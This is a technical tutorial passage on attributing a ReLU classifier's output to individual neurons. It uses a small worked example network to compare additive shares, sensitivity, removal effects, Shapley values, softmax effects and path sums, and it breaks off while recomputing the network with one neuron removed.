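# Identifying which neurons contribute to a ReLU network's classification

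## The network, the example and what "contribute" can mean

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or a patient's test results, and assigns it to one of several classes. It computes the answer through layers of small units called neurons, and a typical image classifier has thousands of them. Neuron attribution is the attempt to identify which neurons produced the answer on a given input and how much each one mattered. The reasons for doing this are mostly practical. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) raises the worry that a medical classifier may have learned to detect artefacts in its training images instead of signs of disease. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) traced a face classifier's biased errors on Black women to a few neurons, and switching those off reduced the disparity without much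 loss of accuracy.

Anyone who has a network's weights can reproduce its arithmetic exactly, but the claim that certain neurons "produced" a classification can refer to at least four different quantities.

### A feed-forward ReLU classifier

In a feed-forward network numbers travel one way, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output, with no loops. Each neuron k takes the values a_j that the neurons j of the layer below put out, multiplies each by a weight w_jk, adds up the products and adds a constant b_k, its bias:

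z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k

This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns anything else into zero:

a_k = ReLU(z_k) = max(0, z_k)

The value a_k is the neuron's activation, and it goes up to the next layer. For the first hidden layer the input features play the part of the a_j. From the point of view of neuron j, w_jk is an outgoing weight, the number that multiplies j's activation on its way to neuron k. Training fixes the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, while pre-activations and activations change from one input to the next. (Samek and colleagues write the bias as one more weight, w_0k, from a pretend neuron whose activation is always 1. The arithmetic is identical, and the notation is handy when some of the credit for an output belongs to a bias.)

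Each neuron in a ReLU network has a gate, which is 1 if the neuron's pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron's activation is its gate times its pre-activation. As long as no gate flips, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the network is piecewise linear. Without ReLU, a single such sum would give each output for all inputs, however many layers the network had. Much of the difficulty in attribution comes from gates flipping.

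A ReLU activation is never negative, but an active ReLU can push the output up or down, depending on the weights. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) therefore argue in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that activation alone cannot give the direction of a neuron's contribution. Activation was also a poor guide to the contribution's size when they tested it on 100 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The activation of a filter (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image) had a correlation of only 0.07 with the drop in the class score after they removed the filter.

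The output layer has one unit per class and no ReLU. Its weighted sums are the logits, the raw class scores, which can be positive or negative, and the network predicts the class with the largest one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_d exp(z_d)

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, and its output depends only on the differences between them, so adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. A class's probability can therefore rise because another class's logit fell, which complicates reading contributions off the signs of weights. Attribution work commonly explains the logit rather than the probability. Dhamdhere and colleagues used this pre-softmax score, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) also use it to define the function to explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

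### The example network

A network small enough to compute by hand illustrates the definitions. It has two inputs, x1 and x2; a first hidden layer of four neurons, h1 to h4; a second hidden layer of three neurons, g1 to g3; and two logits, zA and zB, for classes A and B. It has no biases, and any term missing from a formula has a weight of zero. The input is x = (1, 2).

| Neuron | Definition | Pre-activation | Gate | Activation |
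|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(2x1) | 2·1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | ReLU(x1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| h4 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| g1 | ReLU(2h1 − h2 + h4) | 2·2 − 1 + 0 = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| g2 | ReLU(4h2 − h3) | 4·1 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g3 | ReLU(h1 − h3) | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

The activations of the second hidden layer then give the two logits:

zA = 2g1 − g2 − 3g3 = 2·3 − 1 − 3·0 = 5

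zB = g1 + g2 + g3 = 3 + 1 + 0 = 4

The network puts the input in class A because that class's score, 5, is higher than class B's, 4. Softmax gives class A a probability of exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(4)) ≈ 148.4 / 203.0 ≈ 0.731, and class B 0.269. Five of the seven hidden neurons are on. The other two, h4 and g3, have negative pre-activations and output zero.

### Four meanings of "contribute"

Asking what h2 contributed to zA can mean asking how much of the 5 belongs to h2. The answer is then an additive share. Each neuron in a layer gets a signed number R_j, and the numbers in that layer, together with any share that goes to biases, sum to the logit. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, phrase the underlying question as "what makes this image a car?" A logit is already a sum with one term for each neuron in the last hidden layer,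 so the shares there are easy to read. Shares in earlier layers are harder to determine, because requiring the shares of h1 to h4 to sum to 5 gives only one equation in four unknowns. A method needs a further rule for passing relevance down before it can assign a share to each of these neurons.

"Contribute" can also refer to sensitivity, the derivative ∂zA/∂a_j. For h2, this is how fast, and in which direction, zA would change if h2's activation rose slightly. Montavon and colleagues match sensitivity to a different question about the photograph: what makes it more or less a car? They were writing about input features, but the distinction also applies to neurons. Sensitivity is the slope at the current point, so it does not describe how the score got to 5. In a ReLU network, the slope gives the exact change in zA only until a gate flips.

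The removal effect of a neuron is zA with the neuron in place minus zA after its activation is replaced with another value and every later layer is recomputed. A positive removal effect means that the neuron was raising the score. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) calls the same quantity the "marginal contribution". The effect depends on the replacement value, or baseline. Zero is the obvious choice, but Ghorbani and Zou used each filter's mean output over a set of validation images, to cut off the information it carries while keeping the average signal in the layer intact.

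Removal tests a neuron with all the others present. The remaining meaning drops that condition and asks what the neuron adds on average over all combinations of other neurons. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, after a scheme for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Let N be the set of neurons and V(S) the score when only those in a subset S are working. Then Ghorbani and Zou's formula for neuron i is

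φ_i = (1/|N|) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(|N| − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and the binomial coefficient C(|N| − 1, |S|) counts the subsets of the same size as S. In words: measure what i adds to every possible partial network, average within each size, then average over the sizes. For a case that one-at-a-time removal handles poorly, they imagine two neurons that help only when both are present or both absent and do harm when one works alone. The price is the number of combinations. The example network's seven hidden neurons have 2^7 = 128 subsets, which is nothing for a computer. Inception-v3, the image classifier they studied, has 17,216 filters, and there only sampling is feasible.

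These quantities can differ widely, even for a function with a single ReLU. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the derivative at x = 2 is zero. Measured by sensitivity, x contributes nothing there, but setting x back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Suppose we split that x into two neurons with activations a = 1 and b = 1, so that the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Removing a alone leaves the output at 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, and so does removing b alone, so each neuron has a removal effect of zero. Removing both reduces the output to 0. If we average over combinations, each neuron gets one half, since a adds 1 when b is absent and 0 when b is present, and the same holds for b. If we use an additive accounting of the values actually passed forward, both get zero, because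 the ReLU outputs 0 and the constant 1 supplies the whole output. Each neuron is a backup for the other, and whether a backup "contributed" depends on why one is asking.

Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those methods scored input features, but there is no obvious reason to expect closer agreement when methods score neurons. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems a little too strong for neurons. Once someone has fixed the network, the input, the output and the baseline, the removal effect and the average effect are definite numbers, and so is the sensitivity unless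 a pre-activation is exactly zero. Only the additive share requires a further choice, which is the rule for dividing a score among the layers below.

### One input or a whole class

All four quantities are specific to a particular input. Montavon and colleagues reserve "explanation" for finding what contributed to the decision on a given example, and use "interpretation" for an account of how the network represents a class in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) links the two aims to different lines of research, one on why a model made a particular decision and the other on how it solves a general class of problems.

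Swapping the example network's two input values shows why the difference matters. With x = (2, 1), the first hidden layer gives 4, 2, 3 and 1, the second gives 7, 5 and 1, and the logits are zA = 6 and zB = 13. The weights are the same, but the answer is now class B by a wide margin. Both neurons that were inactive are now active, and g3, which had no effect on zA before, now subtracts 3 from it. So "g3 plays no part in class A" is true for the input (1, 2) but not for the network in general. A claim about a whole class, such as Dhamdhere and colleagues' example "yellowness is a salient feature of all bananas", requires scores from many inputs and a way to combine them.

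On the input (1, 2), h4 and g3 are inactive, meaning that their gates are shut on that input. A dead neuron is one whose gate is shut on every input the network can receive, such as a neuron that computes ReLU(−x1 − x2) in a network whose inputs are never negative. The literature does not always make this distinction. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* uses "dead" for any neuron with zero activation on the given input. It is also hard to show by testing that a neuron is inactive on every possible input. A neuron that stayed at zero over ten thousand images may still switch on for the next one, and only an argument from the weights and the range of possible inputs can rule that out.

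### Why a share is not automatically a cause

An additive share describes one run of the network, while a causal claim describes how much the output would have changed if a particular activation had taken another value. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, defines a neuron's causal effect by comparing the model's output under an intervention with its output when left alone. A share can match that difference when a neuron feeds straight into a logit, because the logit is a sum and deleting the neuron removes only its term. Deleting a neuron further back may switch ReLUs in later layers on or off, and then the share from the original run can't be relied on to predict the change in output.

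In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured the gap between a component's share of the score and its effect on the score in two reward models, which are language models that score answers for use in training other models. The final score splits exactly into one term per component plus a few constants, so the shares are exact. Nadaf ranked 64 components by the size of their shares, then by how much the score moved when the component's activation was replaced with its activation from a worse answer. The mean correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. In one test, the components with the largest shares were all in the last three layers, while those with the largest effects were in the first two.

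The evidence is thin because it covers only three pairs of answers for each model, and neither model is a plain ReLU classifier. Some of the gap also comes from how the shares are defined. They measure what Sharkey and colleagues call the direct effect, which goes straight to the output, and leave out the indirect effect through later layers, which is most of what an early layer does. Still, which components hold most of the score and which ones the score depends on were different findings about the same model on the same input, and a reader who had only the first would have guessed wrong about the second.

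Intervening also leaves some ambiguity. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that in transformers, the architecture behind language models, the effect measured by swapping a component's activation includes interaction terms, so it depends on the state of the rest of the model. The two spare neurons above are a small example, because removing neuron a changes the output only if neuron b has already been removed. The effect also depends on the replacement value. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a model of the fly's visual system, treats replacement by zero, by a mean and by a value from another input as three distinct causal questions, and its results suggest that an effect size applies only to the intervention used to measure it. A causal claim about a neuron should therefore name the input, the output and the replacement value.

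For the example network, the task is to find which of the seven hidden neurons raised zA on the input (1, 2), which lowered it, and by how much. The first step is to choose a score and examine the three neurons that feed it directly. The next is to carry the score back to h1 to h4, which requires deciding how to treat negative contributions and neurons at zero. The resulting ranking is then tested by removing neurons. Asking about class A in general makes sense only after that test.

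## The last hidden layer: when the sign of a weight is enough

A neuron in the last hidden layer has only one route to a class score. The network multiplies its activation by an outgoing weight and adds the product to the logit, and no ReLU comes after that. For class c,

z_c = Σ_j a_j w_jc + b_c

Each product a_j w_jc is neuron j's share of the score, and the bias b_c is a share of its own.

In the example network, g1, g2 and g3 have activations 3, 1 and 0, and their weights to class A are 2, −1 and −3:

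g1: 3 · 2 = +6

g2: 1 · (−1) = −1

g3: 0 · (−3) = 0

The shares add up to 5, which is zA. Most meanings of "contribute" give the same number at this layer. Setting g1 to zero takes zA from 5 to −1, so g1's removal effect is also 6. The drop is 6 whichever of the other two neurons are also set to zero, so the Shapley value is 6 as well. Only sensitivity differs, because the slope of zA with respect to an activation is the weight (2 for g1 and −3 for g3).

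The sign test keeps a neuron if its outgoing weight is positive and drops it if the weight is negative. A ReLU activation is never negative, so each active neuron in this layer contributes to a logit with the same sign as its weight, and the test gets the direction right. However, it doesn't measure the size of the contribution. Ranking the three neurons by the size of their weights would put g3 first, even though g3 contributed nothing.

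The test also relies on two things that are easy to overlook. Some networks use activation functions that can output negative numbers, and there a negative activation times a negative weight raises the score. The other assumption is that zero stands for a neuron's absence. Over the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), g1 has activations of 3 and 7, with a mean of 5. Replacing its activation on (1, 2) with that mean would raise zA from 5 to 9, so against this baseline g1 lowered the score by 4 despite its positive weight. (In earlier layers the test fails even with a zero baseline, because a neuron there can reach the score by several routes with ReLUs along the way.)

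### What softmax does with negative numbers

Softmax gives every class a positive probability, even one with a negative logit, because it exponentiates each logit and the exponential of any number is positive. With g1 removed, the logits are zA = −1 and zB = 1. ReLU would turn the −1 into 0, but softmax gives class A a probability of exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.119.

The predicted class can have a negative logit. Logits of −100 and −101 give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, the same as the example's 5 and 4, because both pairs differ by 1. Adding a constant k to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(k), which cancels. Zero is therefore not a special value for a logit, although it is for a pre-activation.

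The sign test can give different results for two networks that always output the same probabilities, because a weight's sign only describes the neuron's effect on one logit. Suppose we add 2 to both of g2's outgoing weights, so that its weight to A goes from −1 to +1 and its weight to B from 1 to 3. On the example input, the logits become 7 and 6, and the probabilities stay at 0.731 and 0.269. The probabilities also stay the same on every other input, since the change always adds the same amount to both logits. But the sign test now counts g2 as supporting class A.

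The same problem can ruin an explanation in a large model. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, applied a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to GPT-2, an early language model that chooses the next word by softmax over its vocabulary. LRP passes a starting number backward through the network, dividing it into shares that sum to that number. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so the shares mostly accounted for an arbitrary offset, and their sum was negative on 99.5% of examples.

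To test the rankings, Chen and colleagues blanked out input words in order of relevance in 300 sentences. A sentence counted as a success if the target word's probability stayed higher when the least relevant words were blanked out first. When the method started from the raw logit, it succeeded on 6% of sentences. Chance is 50%, so the ranking was close to backwards. When it started from the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, it succeeded on 99%. In the example network the average logit is 4.5, so class A's centred score is 0.5 and the shares become +1.5, −1 and 0.

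### The sign that matters for a probability

To find out whether a neuron raises a class's probability, start from the logarithm of softmax:

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_d exp(z_d)

If neuron j's activation rises slightly, the first term changes at the rate w_jc. The second changes at the rate Σ_d exp(z_d) w_jd / Σ_d exp(z_d), which is the sum of p_d w_jd over the classes. So

∂ log p_c / ∂a_j = w_jc − Σ_d p_d w_jd

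The neuron raises a class's probability if its weight to that class is greater than its average weight to all classes, where each class counts in proportion to its current probability. The sign of the weight does not determine whether the probability rises.

The weight from g1 to class B is +1, so g1 passes the sign test for B, and it contributes 3 of the 4 points in zB. But g1's weight to A is 2, and its average weight is 0.731 · 2 + 0.269 · 1 = 1.731. The derivative for B is therefore 1 − 1.731 = −0.731, so increasing g1 makes B less probable. Removing g1 confirms this. B's logit falls from 4 to 1, but A's falls from 5 to −1, which raises B's probability from 0.269 to 0.881 and makes B the predicted class.

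With two classes, the direction of a neuron's effect on a class depends only on which of its two weights is larger, but with more classes it also depends on the input. For example, a neuron might have weights of 1, 2 and 0 to classes A, B and C. On an input where A and B each have a probability of about one half, the neuron's probability-weighted average weight is about 1.5. This is above its weight to A, so the neuron counts against A. On an input where A and C share the probability equally, the average is about 0.5, which is below its weight to A, so the neuron counts in A's favour.

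### Choosing the output to explain

In the example network, the same three neurons contribute differently to different outputs. The figures below are shares for the logits and their difference, and removal effects for the probability.

| Output | Value | g1 | g2 | g3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zA | 5 | +6 | −1 | 0 | What built up A's score? |
| zB | 4 | +3 | +1 | 0 | What built up B's score? |
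| zA − zB | 1 | +3 | −2 | 0 | Why A rather than B? |
| p_A | 0.731 | +0.612 | −0.222 | 0 | What made the network this confident in A? |

A single logit is the simplest choice, but it leaves out effects that act through the other classes' logits. A neuron with a weight of 0 to A and +2 to B does not contribute to zA, but it raises zB when active, which can make the network choose B instead of A. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which scores the components of language models by tracing back a logit, reports the related limitation that stopping at the logit misses certain known components that suppress an answer.

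The difference between two logits can still be broken down exactly, and any constant common to both cancels. Each neuron contributes its activation times the difference between its weights for A and B, so g1 contributes 3 · (2 − 1) = +3 and g2 contributes 1 · (−1 − 1) = −2. The contribution from g1 is half of what it was for A's logit alone, because g1 also supports B. This method requires choosing a rival class for the comparison.

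Recent work on image classifiers suggests that a feature's importance to a classification can change a good deal when the class is compared with a specific rival. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) attributed the difference between two classes' logits to ten "concepts" per class, which are recurring patterns of activation in the layer just before the logits. One concept that counted as evidence for "beagle" in the ordinary ranking favoured "English foxhound" when the question was why the network chose beagle over foxhound. Several others, which presumably respond to hounds or dogs in general, raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference. More of the concepts clearly favoured beagle when the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed that the network confuses with beagles less often.

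Across 202 pairs of classes, removing a pair's two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference more than removing random ones. The advantage over the ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. Visser and colleagues warn against relying on the exact sizes of their scores, since ten concepts reproduce the layer's activations only approximately, whereas a decomposition into the neurons themselves is exact.

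A probability is closest to what most people mean by the network's answer, but the effects of removing neurons separately need not add up to the effect of removing them together. The separate removal effects of g1 and g2 on p_A sum to 0.390. Removing both at once takes both logits to zero and p_A to 0.5, a fall of 0.231.

Probabilities also saturate. The derivative above can be rewritten to separate class c from its rivals:

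∂ log p_c / ∂a_j = (1 − p_c) · [w_jc − Σ_{d≠c} α_d w_jd], with α_d = p_d / (1 − p_c)

The bracket compares the neuron's weight to c with its average weight to the rivals, where each rival counts in proportion to its share of the remaining probability. The factor in front approaches 0 as p_c approaches 1. (The slope of p_c itself, rather than its logarithm, has another factor of p_c, so it also vanishes when the class is very improbable.) Suppose the example network had a bias of 10 on class A. Then p_A would be 0.99998, and removing g1 would lower it only to 0.99966, even though g1 still contributes +3 to zA − zB. The small change in probability is therefore a poor guide to how the network became so confident.

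The bracket on its own is the slope of the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), and it does not shrink to zero as confidence grows. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this argument about a different task, tracing a language model's answers to its training documents. The gradient of the usual training loss, −log p, contains the factor 1 − p, which can wipe out the signal for confident answers. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits stays bounded away from zero. With two classes the log-odds is zA − zB, and with more it compares A with all the other classes together rather than with one chosen rival.

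It is harder to say how much the choice matters in practice. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ranked the words of 120 questions by their importance to a language model's answers, varying only whether the number being explained was a word's logit, its log-probability or its probability. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

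That last figure is surprising at first, because the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. The rankings probably differ because Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and p changes along that path. The study ranked input words in one language model, so the correlations may not hold for neurons in a classifier.

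For a question about a classification, the difference between the top two logits seems the best default, or the log-odds when several classes are in contention. The logit zA is easier to follow by hand, and using it loses little because zA − zB is also a weighted sum of g1, g2 and g3, with weights 1, −2 and −4. Any method that traces zA back to the earlier layers can trace the difference in the same way.

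### Neurons that rule classes out

Ignoring negative evidence is a problem for networks that don't recognise each class mainly by detecting its features. One sparse network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, appears to identify most digits by ruling out the others. Two of its hidden units are roughly "not-a-0" detectors, which respond to ink in the centre of the image, near the corners or at the extreme edges, where a zero has none. Others behave as "not-a-9" and "not-a-4" detectors. These labels are loose because they come from looking at the weights and a few inputs. The "not-a-9" units, for example, also affect the scores for 0 and 4.

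ReLU makes a "not-a-4 detector" different from a 4 detector with a negative weight. A 4 detector has graded activations for images that resemble a 4 and outputs zero for everything else. A not-a-4 detector's activation can indicate how strongly an image conflicts with being a 4, because it is zero for a good 4 and graded for the rest.

The network tells a 7 from a 1 using two "not-a-1" units, which both respond strongly to the foot of the 7. This is surprising, because a 1 also has a foot, but it seems to result from how the images were prepared. MNIST centres each digit on its centre of mass, and a 7 has most of its ink near the top, so its foot ends up closer to the bottom edge than a 1's can.

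Suppose someone explains why the network called this image a 7 by decomposing the logit for 7 and keeping only the neurons with positive weights. The explanation would miss the not-a-1 units because they act on the logit for 1, even though they separated the two digits. These units have large positive shares in the difference z7 − z1. They would also appear as negative terms in a decomposition of the logit for 1, as long as negative terms were kept.

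### Explanations that look alike for every class

In the late 2010s, researchers noticed that some methods gave nearly the same explanation whichever class they chose as the target. In 2018, Gu, Yang and Tresp applied LRP to three image classifiers and drew heatmaps of the relevant pixels (*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*). The maps for a network's three most probable classes were almost identical, and so was a map for ten classes picked at random from its top hundred. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" and "elephant" maps each highlighted both animals.

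Gu and colleagues attributed this to the ReLU gates. Relevance can reach only active neurons, and those are the same whichever class the backward pass starts from. The gates can't be the whole explanation, because the relevance each active neuron receives can still differ in size and sign between classes. The propagation rule they used above the first layer also follows only positive weights, and dropping the negative terms removes much of what distinguishes the classes.

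Their remedy, contrastive LRP (CLRP), changes where the backward pass starts. LRP conventionally starts with the model's output or with 1, as *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) notes, and gives every other class a starting relevance of zero. CLRP computes a second map for an imaginary opposite class, such as "non-zebra", subtracts it from the first and replaces any negative results with zero. One version, CLRP1, builds the opposite map by spreading the target's score evenly over all the other classes. The other, CLRP2, keeps the target class but reverses the signs of its last-layer weights.

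On the example network with target A, ordinary LRP with the positive-weights rule assigns the whole 5 to g1, because only g1 has a positive weight to A. For the opposite map, CLRP1 starts with 5 on class B and divides it 3 to 1 between g1 and g2. After subtraction, g1 has 5 − 3.75 = +1.25 and g2 has 0 − 1.25 = −1.25. CLRP2 reverses the weights, which assigns the opposite map's whole 5 to g2, so the result is +5 for g1 and −5 for g2. Both versions show that g1 favours A, as the logit difference does, but their sizes differ from its +3 and −2.

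In one test, Gu and colleagues found the most relevant pixel for the correct class, replaced a 9-by-9 patch around it with the dataset's average, and measured how far the class's output fell. These are the average falls for two networks over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Plain gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
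| Guided Backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| CLRP1 | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |

CLRP beat LRP clearly on AlexNet but only slightly on VGG16. The best score on VGG16 went to Guided Backpropagation, an older heatmap method that Gu and colleagues describe as unable to tell classes apart, so the test can't be measuring class discrimination very well. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a method that always highlights it can score well. CLRP also consistently beat LRP in a "pointing game", which checks whether the relevant pixels fall inside a box drawn around the correct object, but this test has much the same weakness.

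Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that CLRP1 spreads its penalty evenly over all the non-target classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for example, if the target is a zebra and the picture also shows an elephant, CLRP1 penalises the elephant class no more than classes absent from the picture, such as teapot. They also constructed a small network in which the equal penalties cancel all the relevance of a neuron that strongly supports the target, so the credit goes to the wrong input.

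Their alternative, softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP), starts from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to each logit. The target t gets p_t(1 − p_t), and every other class n gets −p_t p_n. With three classes at probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the starting relevances are 0.24, −0.234 and −0.006, so nearly all the negative relevance goes to the second class. CLRP1 would divide it equally between the second and third. In the two-class example, SGLRP starts from 0.197 and −0.197 and CLRP1 from 5 and −5, which differ only in scale. Under both methods the starting values sum to zero, so the shares in lower layers no longer add up to a class's score, as they do when a single logit is divided.

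The tests in this work suited the question better. Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG16 with the correct class as the target. Masking the patch that SGLRP ranked highest lowered the target's probability more than masking the one chosen by LRP or CLRP, at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, a rival heatmap method, did slightly better than SGLRP for patches of 5 pixels or more. Iwana and colleagues noted that a method may do well on this test just by finding the most prominent object, so they ran it again with the second most probable class as the target. This time SGLRP did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind CLRP. Masking LRP's top patch raised the target's probability, which suggests that LRP had highlighted the other object. SGLRP still did badly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it.

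Starting from the probability also works for methods other than LRP. Wang and Wang proposed this in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. For most gradient-based methods, explaining the probability amounts to subtracting the other classes' explanations, weighted by the α_d in the bracket above, from the target's explanation. On nine networks, they slightly changed image pixels in the direction given by each kind of explanation. Changes based on the logit alone raised the logit, while changes based on explanations that subtracted the weighted mix, or just the strongest rival, raised the probability and the accuracy.

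Eriksson and colleagues also tested photographs of birds for which the network had a plausible second choice. The second choice's probability, calculated over the top two classes only, averaged 0.288 at first. They then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM, a coarser relative of Guided Grad-CAM, marked as favouring the second choice. This raised the average to 0.461 when the regions were chosen from the logit, so the network still preferred its first choice on average, and to 0.759 when they were chosen from the softmax probability. These figures are close to those in the original paper, although the heatmaps did not look like the published ones and one of the original equations contained an error.

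## Earlier layers: why the sign test fails

The neurons h1 to h4 have no weights to class A or class B, so they affect the logits only through g1, g2 and g3. Since g2 counts against A, a neuron that raises g2 also counts against A through that path. An outgoing weight in this layer therefore gives the effect on the next neuron, while the effect on the class also depends on everything after that neuron.

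### The logit as a sum over paths

Let G1, G2 and G3 be the gates of g1, g2 and g3. Writing each activation in the formula for zA as gate times pre-activation gives

zA = 2·G1·(2h1 − h2 + h4) − G2·(4h2 − h3) − 3·G3·(h1 − h3)

We can replace each of h1 to h4 in the same way, with its gate times a weighted sum of x1 and x2. Multiplying everything out gives one term per path, where a path is a route from an input to the logit through one neuron per layer. Each term is the product of the input, the weights along the path and the gates of the neurons on it. A path is open if all its gates are 1. Otherwise it is closed, and its term is zero.

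For a network of any depth, the logit of class c is

z_c = Σ_p s_p · W_p · G_p

The index p runs over all paths that end at class c, W_p is the product of the weights on the path, and G_p is the product of its gates. The starting value s_p is an input feature x_i or, for paths that begin at a hidden neuron, that neuron's bias b_k. The class's own bias counts as a path with no weights or gates. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) gives this formula for networks without biases. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) includes biases and extends the formula to networks with skip connections.

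The example network has ten paths to class A, and five of them are open on the input (1, 2):

| Path | Product of weights | State | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → g1 → A | 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 | open | +8 |
| x1 → h2 → g1 → A | 1 · (−1) · 2 = −2 | open | −2 |
| x1 → h2 → g2 → A | 1 · 4 · (−1) = −4 | open | −4 |
| x1 → h3 → g2 → A | 1 · (−1) · (−1) = 1 | open | +1 |
| x2 → h3 → g2 → A | 1 · (−1) · (−1) = 1 | open | +2 |
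| x1 → h1 → g3 → A | 2 · 1 · (−3) = −6 | closed at g3 | 0 |
| x1 → h3 → g3 → A | 1 · (−1) · (−3) = 3 | closed at g3 | 0 |
| x2 → h3 → g3 → A | 1 · (−1) · (−3) = 3 | closed at g3 | 0 |
| x1 → h4 → g1 → A | 1 · 1 · 2 = 2 | closed at h4 | 0 |
| x2 → h4 → g1 → A | (−1) · 1 · 2 = −2 | closed at h4 | 0 |

The terms add up to 5, which is zA. Listing paths is practical only in a network this small. A network with 784 inputs (one per pixel of an MNIST digit) and three hidden layers of 100 neurons has 784 million paths to each class. A backward pass through the layers can compute the same sums without listing the paths.

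### One neuron's share of the paths

To find what a neuron in the first hidden layer does to zA, collect the terms that pass through it:

zA = (4·G1 − 3·G3)·h1 − (2·G1 + 4·G2)·h2 + (G2 + 3·G3)·h3 + 2·G1·h4

The number that multiplies each activation is the neuron's path sum, the total of the weight products over its open paths to the logit. On the input (1, 2), G1 and G2 are 1 and G3 is 0, so

zA = 4h1 − 6h2 + h3 + 2h4 = 8 − 6 + 3 + 0 = 5

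The outgoing weight is only one factor in each path's product. Each negative weight further along the path flips the product's sign, and a closed gate makes the product zero. A neuron usually has several open paths, so the sign of its path sum also depends on the sizes of their products.

The sign test gets h3 wrong. Both of its outgoing weights are −1, so under the test it would count as evidence against A. But h3 contributes +3 to zA, because it inhibits g2, and g2 lowers A's score. Neuroscientists call the inhibition of an inhibitor disinhibition. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives an example from the cortex, where inhibitory cells that express vasoactive intestinal peptide inhibit cells that express somatostatin, which in turn inhibit pyramidal cells. Activity in the first type therefore reduces the inhibition of the pyramidal cells. The path sum of h3 is G2 + 3·G3, which can't be negative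 whatever the gates are, so h3 never counts against A in this network.

The outgoing weights of h2 have different signs, −1 to g1 and +4 to g2, but both hurt A. The −1 reduces g1, a neuron that supports A, and the +4 increases g2, a neuron that opposes A. The two products are −2 and −4, and h2 has the most negative contribution in its layer. Adding the outgoing weights gives +3, which wrongly suggests that h2 supports A.

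The sign test does get h1 right, since both its outgoing weights are positive and it contributes +8. However, h1's weight of +1 to g3 has no effect on this input because g3 is off. If g3 were on, that path would subtract 3 from h1's path sum, leaving 1. This happens on the input (2, 1), where h1 has the same weights but a quarter of the influence per unit of activation.

A gate can also reverse the sign of a neuron's influence. For class B, the path sum of h2 is −G1 + 4·G2, which is +3 on the input (1, 2). On the input (1, 5), h3 rises to 6 and turns off g2, so h2's path sum for B becomes −1. No rule that uses only the weights can determine the direction of h2's influence on class B, because that direction changes with the input.

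### What happens when h3 is removed

Suppose someone uses the sign test to simplify the network. They keep h1 and h4, whose outgoing weights are all positive, keep h2 because its weights sum to +3, and set h3 to zero. The second hidden layer and the logits become

g1 = ReLU(2·2 − 1 + 0) = 3

g2 = ReLU(4·1 − 0) = 4

g3 = ReLU(2 − 0) = 2

zA = 2·3 − 4 − 3·2 = −4

zB = 3 + 4 + 2 = 9

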